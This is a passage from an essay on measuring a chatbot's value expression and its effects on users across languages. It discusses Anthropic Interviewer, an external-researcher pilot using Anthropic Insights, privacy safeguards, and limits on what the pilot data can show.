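Small languages need special care because they produce fewer conversations. The chatbot's answers in one of these languages could get worse for months before the change showed in the average across all languages, or a company might leave the language out of its report. Developers could collect conversations in these languages over a longer period and ask native speakers to review a sample, with users' permission.

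### Measuring what happens to users

Monitoring shows which values a chatbot expresses, but not how those values affect users. Anthropic could use Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude interviews people, to study the questions it has proposed about users' wellbeing, trust and decisions. Linking the answers to the values Claude expressed would let the company start by fixing the differences between languages that matter most to users.

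Such correlations can be misleading, though. In early results from a group at Oxford, users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have cheered people up, or cheerful people may have prompted warmer replies. Random assignment, as in the proposed test of feedback on the bakery plan, would distinguish between these explanations.

The AI interviewer might also behave differently across languages, which could affect users' answers. If it is warmer in Hindi than in Russian, Hindi speakers might report more trust partly because of how it asked. To check for this, human interviewers could repeat some of the interviews, or users could answer the same questions on a plain form.

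People who take part in the interviews give up some privacy. Anthropic says it may combine interview answers with aggregated summaries of a person's use of Claude, and may share study data with selected researchers or journalists, depending on participants' choices. This data is useful for studying harm, but users in trouble with their employer or family may have good reasons to refuse, and the results would then leave out some of the people most at risk.

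Outside researchers have also begun to get access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks with consequences for others or results that are hard to undo, and that people usually adapted Claude's output before using it.

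In the pilot, researchers wrote questions, and a tool called Anthropic Insights had Claude answer them for each conversation. The researchers saw only categories and totals, never the conversations themselves. Researchers studying language effects could ask whether Claude assumed a country, whether the user corrected it, and how often users in each language disagreed with Claude's advice. Anyone can examine the pilot's summary data, and researchers can register their interest in future studies.

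Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several limits of the method. Claude will give an answer for every conversation, even when there is nothing to base it on. If asked about users' attitude to running, for example, it might infer dislike from a request for book recommendations. A researcher who asks whether each reply puts career or family first should therefore include "neither" as an option. Researchers can practise on WildChat, where they can read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

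To protect privacy, the tool drops any category with too few users. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in the pilot data and failed. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will make it harder to study subjects such as elder care in a language with few speakers, where there may be only a few conversations.

Anthropic's agreements with the research groups let them publish inconvenient findings and limit Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic's staff still decided which results to share, and they removed or edited categories covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic gave the researchers a reason for each removal or edit, but they could not check those decisions against the conversations.

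Each study also drew a new random sample from a fixed period, so none could follow the same person over time. Insights could show that Hindi-speaking owners question Claude's feedback less often than Russian-speaking ones. To learn whether those owners went on to sign bad leases, researchers would have to recruit them and follow up months later.
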